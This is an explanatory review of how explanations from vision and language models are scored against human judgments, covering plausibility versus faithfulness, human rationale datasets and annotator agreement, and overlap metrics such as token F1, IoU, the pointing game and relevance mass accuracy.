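# Measuring whether explanations of vision and language models match human judgments

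## What does it mean for an explanation to match human judgment?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. A neural network that sorts photographs passes each one through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, meaning anything offered as the reason for an output. A common way to judge whether an explanation is good is to compare it with what a person would have said.

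Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a dog on a lawn "dog", and an explanation method produces a heatmap, a coloured layer whose warm areas are meant to show which parts of the photo counted most towards the label. Most people will accept the heatmap if the warm area covers the dog, but if it covers the lawn they will object that grass does not make an animal a dog. But many photos of dogs are taken on lawns, so the classifier may have learned to rely on the grass, in which case the heatmap people object to is the accurate one.

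### Four forms of explanation

The heatmap is a saliency map, which scores each pixel or small area by how much it counted towards the output. Highlighted words apply the same idea to text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes versions that score single words and others that score pairs of words or phrases, since one word can matter because of another. For example, a fact-checking model might give weight to the name "Rodney" in a claim only because the same name appears in the evidence.

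A concept-based explanation names human-readable features and gives each a weight. For the dog photo, it might give high weights to "muzzle", "ear" and "tail" and a weight near zero to "wheel". Some models produce such lists by design. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts which concepts the image contains, then uses a simple classifier to predict the label from those predictions.

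Free-text explanations are ordinary sentences, such as "this is a dog because it has a muzzle and floppy ears". A model can write the explanation before, after or together with its answer. The order matters because an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. Sun treats chain of thought, the steps a language model writes on the way to an answer, as a separate form, though it is also free text.

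Saliency maps come from several families of methods. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would change another. The last convolutional layer of an image network is a stack of coarse grids that respond to patterns such as object parts, and Grad-CAM calculates how strongly increasing each grid's values would raise the "dog" score. If *y* is that score and *A*ₖ is grid number *k*, the grid's weight *α*ₖ is the average of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ over all positions, and the map is max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ).

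LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the photo into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records the classifier's "dog" probability for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts those probabilities from which patches are present, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The patches with the largest positive weights make up the map.

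*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. SHAP uses a rule from game theory in which a patch's value is the change in the output when that patch joins a set of others, averaged over the possible sets.

Different algorithms can give conflicting explanations for the same model and input, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on scoring explanations without human experiments. So the dog map and the lawn map could both come from the same classifier and photo.

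### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes "plausibility", how convincing an explanation is to people, from "faithfulness", how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In practice, many researchers measure plausibility by checking whether a method highlights the same words or regions that annotators marked. Sun reasonably calls this agreement a proxy, since people can be convinced by an explanation they would not have given themselves.

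An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. If the classifier relied on the lawn, a map highlighting the lawn is faithful but implausible, and a map highlighting the dog is plausible but unfaithful. If it relied on the dog, the dog map is both faithful and plausible, and the lawn map is neither. Either map could appear in either case, so someone who sees only the photo and the map can't tell which region the classifier used.

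Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the same four cases with a picture of a bird. They mark only one, a sound model with a faithful map, as a case where a viewer who judges by visual plausibility reaches the right conclusion. That seems slightly too pessimistic about the case where a classifier relies on the lawn and the map highlights the lawn, because people can learn something from a map that looks wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a classifier for wolves and huskies. They trained it on 20 images chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as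 a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The students blamed the classifier, though they could have decided that the maps were broken. They were right, but only the experimenters knew that for certain, because they had built the flaw into the classifier.

The opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is easiest to produce with free text. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations people wrote. Because it has learned what people say about dogs, it could write "muzzle and floppy ears" for a classifier that had used only grass. That may be a true description of the dog, but it doesn't explain what the classifier did. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) raises the same worry about models that answer questions about images and then justify their answers. If the part that writes the justification receives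 the question and the predicted answer, it can compose a sensible reason from those alone.

How much this matters depends on who reads the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

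Faithfulness also comes in degrees, so calling the lawn map "faithful" is a simplification. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a fully faithful explanation would have to describe the entire model, and nobody could understand such a description of a deep network. They expect more faithful maps to usually be harder to read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses information and will therefore be wrong on some inputs, so researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

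### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts the people who would use the system to work on the real task, or on part of it. If an animal shelter sorted its photos with the dog classifier, the staff would do their usual job with the heatmaps, and the researchers would count how many of the classifier's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include a demanding baseline, namely how much an explanation from another human being helps.
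- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two heatmaps. In forward simulation, they see the photo and the explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must work out what would have to change for the model to give a different one.
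- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. A formal definition, such as how few features an explanation uses, serves as a proxy for quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without human subjects most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or proxy in question. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. This follows from their definition of interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which makes a computed score a cheaper substitute for asking people.

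Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgments of quality should not be used in a test of faithfulness. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion above, which concerns whether people can understand an explanation, not whether it describes the model accurately. A metric described as "evaluated without people" may therefore either approximate human judgment or measure something that human judgment can't. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics in their review into 41 groups, which cover qualities including plausibility and fidelity to the model.

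### What human labels can and cannot settle

We can't compute from the network alone whether a viewer finds an explanation right, clear or useful, so we have to ask people. These three judgments can differ. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog as the reason for the label "cat". The heatmap is perfectly clear, but no one would explain the label that way. The study's 24 annotators therefore answered six separate questions, rating saliency maps and concept-based explanations on a five-point scale.

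Human judgment is just as necessary for deciding whether a model uses the cues people use, or the cues they think it should use. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses and found from its heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. To recognise this as a fault, someone had to know that hair has no bearing on whether a person is a doctor. The training images came from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

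Researchers can learn about the model from such a comparison only to the extent that the map is faithful. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for a question-answering model with where people had looked in the same images to answer the same questions. The rank correlation over 1,374 pairs of questions and images was 0.136, where random maps would score zero. They took this as a sign that the model was surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions. But the correlation is low enough that the model may mostly have used different regions from people, or the maps may have shown its regions badly. The correlation alone can't show which of these happened.

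Human labels cannot show what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance to use as an answer key. The labels people supply reflect their beliefs about what the model should have used, and those beliefs are least helpful when the model is wrong. If a classifier labels a cat "dog", for example, it is hard to say which pixels an annotator should mark as the reason.

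An explanation can improve users' decisions without accurately describing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve.

When researchers build the model or the data themselves, as with the snow behind the wolves, they can know the decisive feature beforehand and check an explanation against it. They know it from how they built the model or data, not from anyone's opinion of the heatmap. For other models, researchers mostly have to change the input and see how the output changes.

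### Words with two meanings

Published results can be hard to compare because several terms name both a question for people and a computed score.

| Term | As a question for people | As a computed score |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Kazmierczak and colleagues ask whether the explanation fits how the rater would explain the label, and whether the rater would trust it | Ribeiro and colleagues test whether a simulated user trusts the right predictions |
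| Complexity | Kazmierczak and colleagues ask whether the explanation is easy to understand | Ribeiro and colleagues count the non-zero weights in a linear explanation |
| Robustness | Kazmierczak and colleagues ask how much the explanation changed after they altered the image | Kazmierczak and colleagues also compute the largest difference between the maps before and after adding noise |

The simulated user in the first row is a program. Ribeiro and colleagues label a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and the program rejects a prediction if discounting those features in the explanation would change it. Jacovi and Goldberg list "trustworthy" and "robustness" among the words that others have used for faithfulness or something close to it.

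The computed and human-rated versions of a term can also disagree. A heatmap with ten patches scattered over the dog and the lawn is simpler by the count of weights than one with thirty patches in the shape of a dog, but a viewer may well find the second easier to read. To measure robustness, Kazmierczak and colleagues showed their annotators light alterations that left the label unchanged, where a good map should stay the same, and strong ones that changed the label, where a good map should change too. The computed score does not depend on the label, so if an alteration turns "dog" into "cat" and the heatmap changes with it, the change would lower the computed score but raise the annotators' ratings.

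## How are human labels for explanations collected, and how far do people agree?

People can either see an input with its label and mark what they think is the reason for that label, or see a finished explanation and rate it. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) compares the two approaches. Marks do not depend on any particular explanation, so researchers can reuse them to score later methods. Ratings apply only to the explanations people saw, and seeing an explanation may change a person's idea of what the reason is.

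### Object outlines

The easiest human labels to obtain are those that already exist. Image datasets such as PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 kinds of object, come with boxes or segmentation masks (exact outlines) that researchers use to train programs to locate objects. A heatmap for "dog" scores well if its warm area lies inside the dog's outline. But the outline only marks where the dog is. It doesn't show why the photo counts as a photo of a dog, since it gives the tail as much weight as the face and gives the lawn none.

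In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked crowd workers to mark what best represented the label in 1,100 photos and 400 texts, with ten workers for each item. In the photos, workers drew a loop around the areas that explained the object. The ten loops were combined into a graded mask that gives more weight to pixels chosen by more workers, and in the masks for animals, the faces stood out.

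The researchers then trimmed each mask to the object's exact outline to remove accidental marks. This also removed any background that a worker had marked on purpose, so a heatmap compared with these masks gets no credit for highlighting the lawn either.

Mohseni and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 photos of cats and dogs against both the graded masks and the plain outlines. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.896, but a statistical test showed that they were not interchangeable, so the researchers concluded that the graded masks contain extra information. That test seems weak support, since two standards that weight pixels differently would hardly give identical scores. Ratings of the same heatmaps by 200 other workers are better evidence, because they correlated more strongly with the scores from the graded masks (0.428) than with the scores from the outlines (0.268).

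### Highlighted words

For text, annotators usually highlight words or sentences. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought seven datasets of these highlights into one format. The smallest has 2,000 film reviews and the largest has about 569,000 pairs of sentences.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. The kind annotators produce depends largely on their instructions. Annotators of the original film-review dataset were not told to mark all the evidence, and they marked about 7% of the text in the validation set. When DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all of it, the share was 19%. For articles about clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. A method that highlights a fifth of a review would therefore seem to highlight too much when compared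 with the original annotations, but about the right amount when compared with the comprehensive ones.

Thorough marking is also slow and expensive. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes to mark each clinical article, at a cost of about $13. Each article had only one reader, so agreement can't be measured.

When several people mark the same text, Cohen's kappa measures how much any two of them agree beyond chance. A simpler measure, the share of words that both treat alike, is misleadingly high because most words stay unmarked, so two people marking at random would often agree. If *p*ₒ is this observed share and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

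Suppose two annotators read a review of 100 words and each marks 20. They both mark 12 of the words and both leave 72 unmarked, so they agree on 84 words and *p*ₒ is 0.84. If each had marked 20 words at random, the chance of both marking a given word would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance of both leaving it unmarked would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The sum of these, *p*ₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

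DeYoung and colleagues report these values:

| Dataset | Task | Whose marks they compared | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | Each of three annotators with the majority | 199 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative opinion | Each of two annotators with the majority | 96 | 0.71 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Each of three annotators with the majority | 9,807 | 0.74 |
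| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | Members of the research team with the existing marks | 100 | 0.62 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | Members of the research team with the existing marks | 99 | 0.73 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | Members of the research team with the existing marks | 24 | 0.85 |

They describe all of these figures as substantial agreement or better. But in the first three rows, each annotator is compared with a majority that includes their own labels, which makes agreement higher than it would be between two independent people. The highest value is based on 24 documents.

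Agreement is lower when the label is a matter of opinion. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If the majority chose one of the first two, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify the label, on average between five and six per post. The researchers could not always get the original workers to do the highlighting, so some people were justifying a label that someone else had chosen.

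Mathew and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.46, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two annotators. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives separate values for the same dataset, 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. The paper also uses HateBRXplain, a 2025 dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment only as offensive or not, and agreement was 0.75 for labels but 0.62 for words, so people who mostly agree on a label can still differ about the reason for it.

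Some HateXplain labels may also be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts for which a classifier contradicted the human label. They judged 335 of the human labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that contained insults aimed at a group. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, this doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. A post wrongly labelled "normal" also has no human-highlighted words to compare with an explanation that points to the insult.

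A newer shortcut is to have people check rationales drafted by a language model. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people checked drafts for 195 sentences from film reviews and 51 sentences judged for grammar. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.84 on the film reviews and 0.64 on the grammar sentences. These figures are hard to compare with agreement between people who highlight text independently, because both checkers started from the same draft.

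### Unblurring and painting images

Another approach is to hide an image and record which parts people choose to uncover. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed crowd workers a blurred photo and a question such as "How many players are visible?" The workers rubbed areas with the mouse to sharpen them.

Workers sharpened parts of blurred photos in three versions of the task. In the first, they had to find the answer to a question themselves, and they sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. In the second, they saw the answer and sharpened only as much as another person would need to answer correctly. In the third, they also saw the original photo. A new group then answered the questions from the sharpened images, and their accuracy was 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% respectively, against 80.0% with the original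 photos. The second version worked best, but its workers were selecting evidence for somebody else, which may differ from what they would have looked at to find the answer themselves.

The VQA-HAT dataset has human attention maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs, made by about 800 workers. Each validation pair has three maps, and the average rank correlation between people was 0.623. The attention maps of two question-answering models, which show how strongly each model weighted each area of the image, had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.26 with the human maps.

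A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer did much better than the best model, correlating with the human maps at 0.497. This is probably because its maps and people's maps both favour the middle of the photo. Even a plain blob in the centre correlated with the human maps at 0.458. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the blob, the program fell to −0.063 and the best model to 0.114, which put the model ahead but not far above chance.

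A newer model does not match the level of agreement between humans on this dataset either, and its score depends heavily on how researchers compute the map. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) applied several explanation methods to one large vision-language model and compared the maps with averages of at least three human maps. The model and its answers stayed the same, but the correlations ranged from −0.153 to 0.250, with Shen's own method scoring highest.

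ClickMe is an online game that collects marks for object recognition on a much larger scale. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, showed players a photo and its label and asked them to paint the parts most useful for recognising the object. The game gave a neural network only the painted parts, and the round ended when the network classified the object correctly or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points. In about eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 photos, or roughly 2.4 per photo.

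Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players learned to paint what helps the network rather than what helps people. The 200 most active players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first.

After some blurring, two ClickMe players' maps for the same photo had an average rank correlation of 0.58. Maps for two different photos correlated at 0.18, which shows how much agreement comes from general habits such as painting near the middle. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) notes that players favoured the front or face of an object, whereas a segmentation mask would include the whole body.

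Linsley and colleagues also checked that the parts painted in ClickMe help people recognize what a photo shows. They flashed partly hidden photos at 120 participants, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Participants reached their best accuracy once 40% of the ClickMe area was visible, which was 6% of the pixels. Another group, shown areas chosen from maps of where people look without a task, needed the full image to reach the same accuracy.

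### Eye tracking

Marking is slow and deliberate, and people may mark what they think they should have used. *WebQAmGaze* (2023) therefore proposes recording people's eye movements while they read. Participants read short passages in front of their own webcams to answer a question that stayed on the screen.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, used these recordings from 126 readers of English, 51 of Spanish and 19 of German. They averaged each word's share of the reading time over readers and tested how well this identified the words that annotators had marked as the answer. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen answer word received more reading time than a randomly chosen other word, so 0.5 is chance. The average scores were between 0.59 and 0.73.

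Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input words, picked out the answer words better than human gaze did, with values from about 0.67 to 0.96. Gaze matches the answer less closely because readers have to read the rest of the passage to find it, and they spend longer on long words whatever the question is. Gaze may still be good enough for comparing explanation methods, since Brandl and colleagues found that rankings based on gaze were similar to those based on the marked answers.

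Whether viewers have a task matters for images too. *Attend to Anything* (2026) pools more than 1.75 million records of eye fixations on images and video, some from free viewing and some from viewers with a task, and attaches a description of the conditions to each source dataset. Only the records from viewers with a task are much use as evidence of people's reasons, because people without a task look at whatever stands out.

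### Written reasons

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs in their own words. Each pair was already labeled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, a person holding a stick cannot be walking away empty-handed, because holding a stick takes a hand. Workers first highlighted the essential words and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

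The rules for highlighting in e-SNLI depended on the label. If the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, workers could highlight words only in the second. This probably helps to explain the kappa of 0.74, since the rules excluded many possible highlights.

Such rules do not make people write the same sentence. Camburu and colleagues compared the third human explanation for each pair with the first two using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of words, and got 22.51. A model's explanations scored almost the same, 22.40. But the researchers read its explanations for 80 pairs it had labelled correctly and judged only about 35% of them right, so shared wording cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers who use e-SNLI usually compare a sample of 50 to 100 examples by hand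 instead.

The human reasons also have faults. Camburu and colleagues replaced 11% of them because they followed empty templates such as "Just because [one sentence] doesn't mean [the other]." They then found an error rate of 9.6% in a sample of 1,000, and nearly 20% for pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. Workers often mentioned only one of several necessary points, which took less time.

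### Ratings and forced choices

Ratings can cover any form of explanation. Mohseni and colleagues recruited 200 workers, who each rated heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well "the AI" explained the object. No one rated a heatmap below 3, although several heatmaps scored very badly against both the outlines and the graded masks. Most of these covered only one animal in a photo of several. Workers also rated the blocky patches of LIME lower than the smooth maps of Grad-CAM, and the maps' accuracy did not explain the difference.

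Raters also penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for including background. The researchers call this a bias, which assumes that the masks are right. Raters might reasonably think a good explanation should cover the whole dog, but if they overlook highlighted background, they would also tend to miss when a classifier relies on the lawn.

In a forced choice, a person sees two explanations and picks the better one. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) used these choices and five-point ratings of similarity to a human explanation to compare texts by 26 graduate students with texts written or revised by a language model. Only one person judged each comparison, which saves money but makes it impossible to measure agreement between judges.

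### Are the marked words enough?

Researchers who score explanations against human rationales have to assume that the rationales contain the evidence a reader needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested this assumption on six datasets by giving classifiers only the words that people had marked. The strongest classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

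The first test used the probability that the classifier gave to its original prediction. If the marked words are sufficient, this probability should hardly fall when the classifier receives only those words, and if they are comprehensive, it should fall sharply when they are removed. Giving RoBERTa only the marked words lowered the probability by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. Removing the marked words lowered it by an average of only about 0.3 to 0.5, so the unmarked text still supported the prediction to a large extent.

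Sometimes the annotator is at fault for leaving relevant text unmarked. For a claim about the year an album came out, one annotator didn't mark the album's title. Another marked only one of two personal attacks in a Wikipedia comment, so the classifier could still recognise the comment from the unmarked one. In other cases the classifier is at fault. A person who sees only "sits" and "laying" can tell that the sentences contradict each other, but the classifier failed to classify them as a contradiction.

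A rationale can even look sufficient because of what the model predicts by default. One harmless comment had no marked words, yet this empty rationale scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency because the model predicts "no attack" for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the scores using the model's output for an empty input.

Human rationales looked better when judged by model accuracy. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with only the marked words than with the full text, in some cases after retraining on marked words. By this test, the rationales were good for fact-checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for short film-review snippets and Wikipedia comments. Part of the gain on e-SNLI may be an artefact, because annotators knew the label and had to follow different highlighting rules for each one. A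 retrained model could therefore learn to predict the label from which words were left.

Shen ran a similar check on images by blurring a photo, restoring the patches that people had sharpened most and measuring how much the model's confidence in its own answer recovered. With up to 30% of the patches restored, the human maps scored 0.50 and the best computed maps 0.42. So the regions people chose were useful to the model, even though those computed maps correlated with the human ones at only 0.25.

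### What disagreement does to the highest possible score

If two annotators disagree, no explanation can fully match both. In the 100-word review, an explanation that copies the first annotator has a kappa of 1 with the first and 0.5 with the second, an average of 0.75. Marking all 28 words that either annotator marked gives the highest possible average, 0.78.

Researchers usually avoid this by merging the marks into one answer key, which makes a perfect score possible again, but what counts as perfect then depends on the merging rule. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses two versions of HateXplain, one with every word that any annotator highlighted and one with only the words that all of them did. For the 100-word review, the first key would have 28 words and the second 12. Muscato and colleagues also use majority votes and "soft" rationales, in which a word's weight depends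 on how many annotators chose it. Soft rationales preserve the disagreement, though with two or three annotators the weights can take only a few values.

For heatmaps, researchers often treat the agreement between people as the ceiling. Linsley and colleagues divide a model's correlation with ClickMe maps by 0.58, the correlation between players. A network trained only to recognise objects scored 63% on this scale, a raw correlation of about 0.37. Low scores are easy to misread because human maps for a different photo would already score 31%.

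A score of 100% is also not the true maximum. Suppose each person's map is a pattern everyone shares plus individual noise. If two such maps correlate at *r*, the shared pattern correlates with each of them at √*r* (exactly for ordinary correlations, approximately for rank correlations). With *r* = 0.58, that is 0.76, or 131% of the supposed ceiling. An explanation that scores 100% therefore matches a random player's map about as well as another player's map would, and a better explanation could still exist.

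This calculation treats all disagreement as noise, but some of it reflects real differences of opinion. VariErrNLI, a dataset of about 500 sentence pairs used in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), tries to separate these differences from mistakes. Four annotators gave each pair every label they considered possible, with a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 combinations of label and reason. They then judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A reason is probably a mistake if the annotator who wrote it rejects it on a second reading. If the other annotators accept a reason they had not thought of, a model explanation that gives the same reason deserves credit, even though it matches only one person's answer.

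## How is the overlap between an explanation and a human label scored?

Researchers measure how closely an explanation matches the words or pixels that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Annotators mostly mark a word or pixel or leave it unmarked, while most explanation methods give every word or pixel a score. Researchers can select the words or pixels that score above some threshold and compare them with the marked ones, or they can use a measure that works on the scores directly.

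### Highlighted words

Suppose a classifier labels this review as positive: "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving." An annotator marks "acting", "superb" and "moving". An explanation method scores "superb" highest, followed by "but", "moving", "plot" and "acting". If researchers keep the method's top four words, two of them are among the annotator's three.

Let *H* be the set of words the annotator marked, *E* the set the method selected, and |*E*| the number of words in *E*.

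- Precision is the share of selected words that the annotator also marked: |*E* ∩ *H*| / |*E*| = 2/4 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the method found: |*E* ∩ *H*| / |*H*| = 2/3 = 0.67.
- Token F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared words by all the words in either set: |*E* ∩ *H*| / |*E* ∪ *H*| = 2/5 = 0.40.

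All of these change with the threshold, although the explanation stays the same:

| Words kept | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

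Highlighting the whole review gives a higher F1 than highlighting the method's top two words. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing this table could report 0.75, so two published F1 scores are comparable only if both studies set the threshold the same way.

For a single text, F1 and IoU always rank two explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Their averages over several texts can rank two methods differently. If one method has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two texts and another has 1.0 and 0.1, the second has the higher average IoU (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.59).

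*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, includes token F1 and a stricter score called IOU-F1. IOU-F1 counts a match only when the IoU between the method's rationale and the human one is above 50%, then calculates F1 from the matches. If we treat the marked words in the review as one rationale, the top four words count as a miss and the top five count as a full match.

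The toolkit's third score, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Researchers move the threshold down the whole ranking, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. They commonly calculate this area by averaging the precision at the rank of each marked word. In the review, the marked words "superb", "moving" and "acting" rank first, third and fifth, so the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76.

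A random order would average 0.45 in a text this short, so that score is less impressive than it sounds. In long texts, the chance level is close to the share of words that annotators marked, so it is higher for the comprehensive film-review marks that DeYoung and colleagues collected than for the original marks.

### Boxes and masks on images

IoU works the same way on images, with pixels in place of words, and still depends on the threshold. It is highest when the warm area matches the whole object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that a classifier may need only part of the object. If a classifier recognises dogs by the face alone, and the face is a fifth of the dog, a map that marks exactly the face has an IoU of 0.2.

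The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang et al., 2016), avoids this problem by using only the map's highest point. That point counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the right category, and as a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over categories.

A hit is easy when the object is large. If a dog fills 60% of the picture, a random point lands on it 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also counted points within 15 pixels of an object as hits, because some methods produce very coarse maps. For a box of 300 by 240 pixels in a picture of 400 by 300, this margin raises a random point's chance of a hit from 60% to 74%.

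Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle. Pointing at the centre of every image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO, a dataset of more crowded scenes. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported scores on a harder subset as well, in which the objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On that subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% for PASCAL VOC and 19.4% for COCO.

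Some explanation methods score lower than always pointing at the centre of the image. Fong and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, repeated the pointing game on PASCAL VOC. Deconvnet, an early method that traces a network's activity back to the pixels, scored 67.5% and 68.6% on two networks, while the centre scored 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 75.5% for Deconvnet on the first network. Fong and colleagues used a converted copy of that network, so the eight-point difference presumably comes from how each team implemented the method and processed its maps.

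*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that misses may be the most informative cases, because the classifier may really have used the background, like the lawn behind the dog. Zhang and colleagues count a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet as a failure. But they explain the error by noting that sinks and faucets often appear together, which suggests that the network had learned to use the faucet and the map was accurate.

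Arras and colleagues proposed two scores that use more of the map than its peak and don't require it to cover the whole object. If *Rᵢ* is the map's value at pixel *i*, then:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the human mask: Σ*Rᵢ* over the mask / Σ*Rᵢ* over the image.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes the *K* highest pixels, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask, and gives the share of them that lie inside it.

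For the dog that fills 60% of the picture, a map with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy of 0.6, and a random ranking has an average rank accuracy of 0.6. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) corrects for this by dividing mass accuracy by the labelled area's share of the image. A uniform map then scores 1 whatever the size of the area, and the highest possible score for the dog is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

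Unlike rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixel values, mass accuracy depends on their size. Suppose every pixel on the dog has the value 2 and every other pixel has the value 1. The mass accuracy is 0.75. Squaring the values raises it to 0.86, but the rank accuracy stays at 1 because the order of the pixels hasn't changed.

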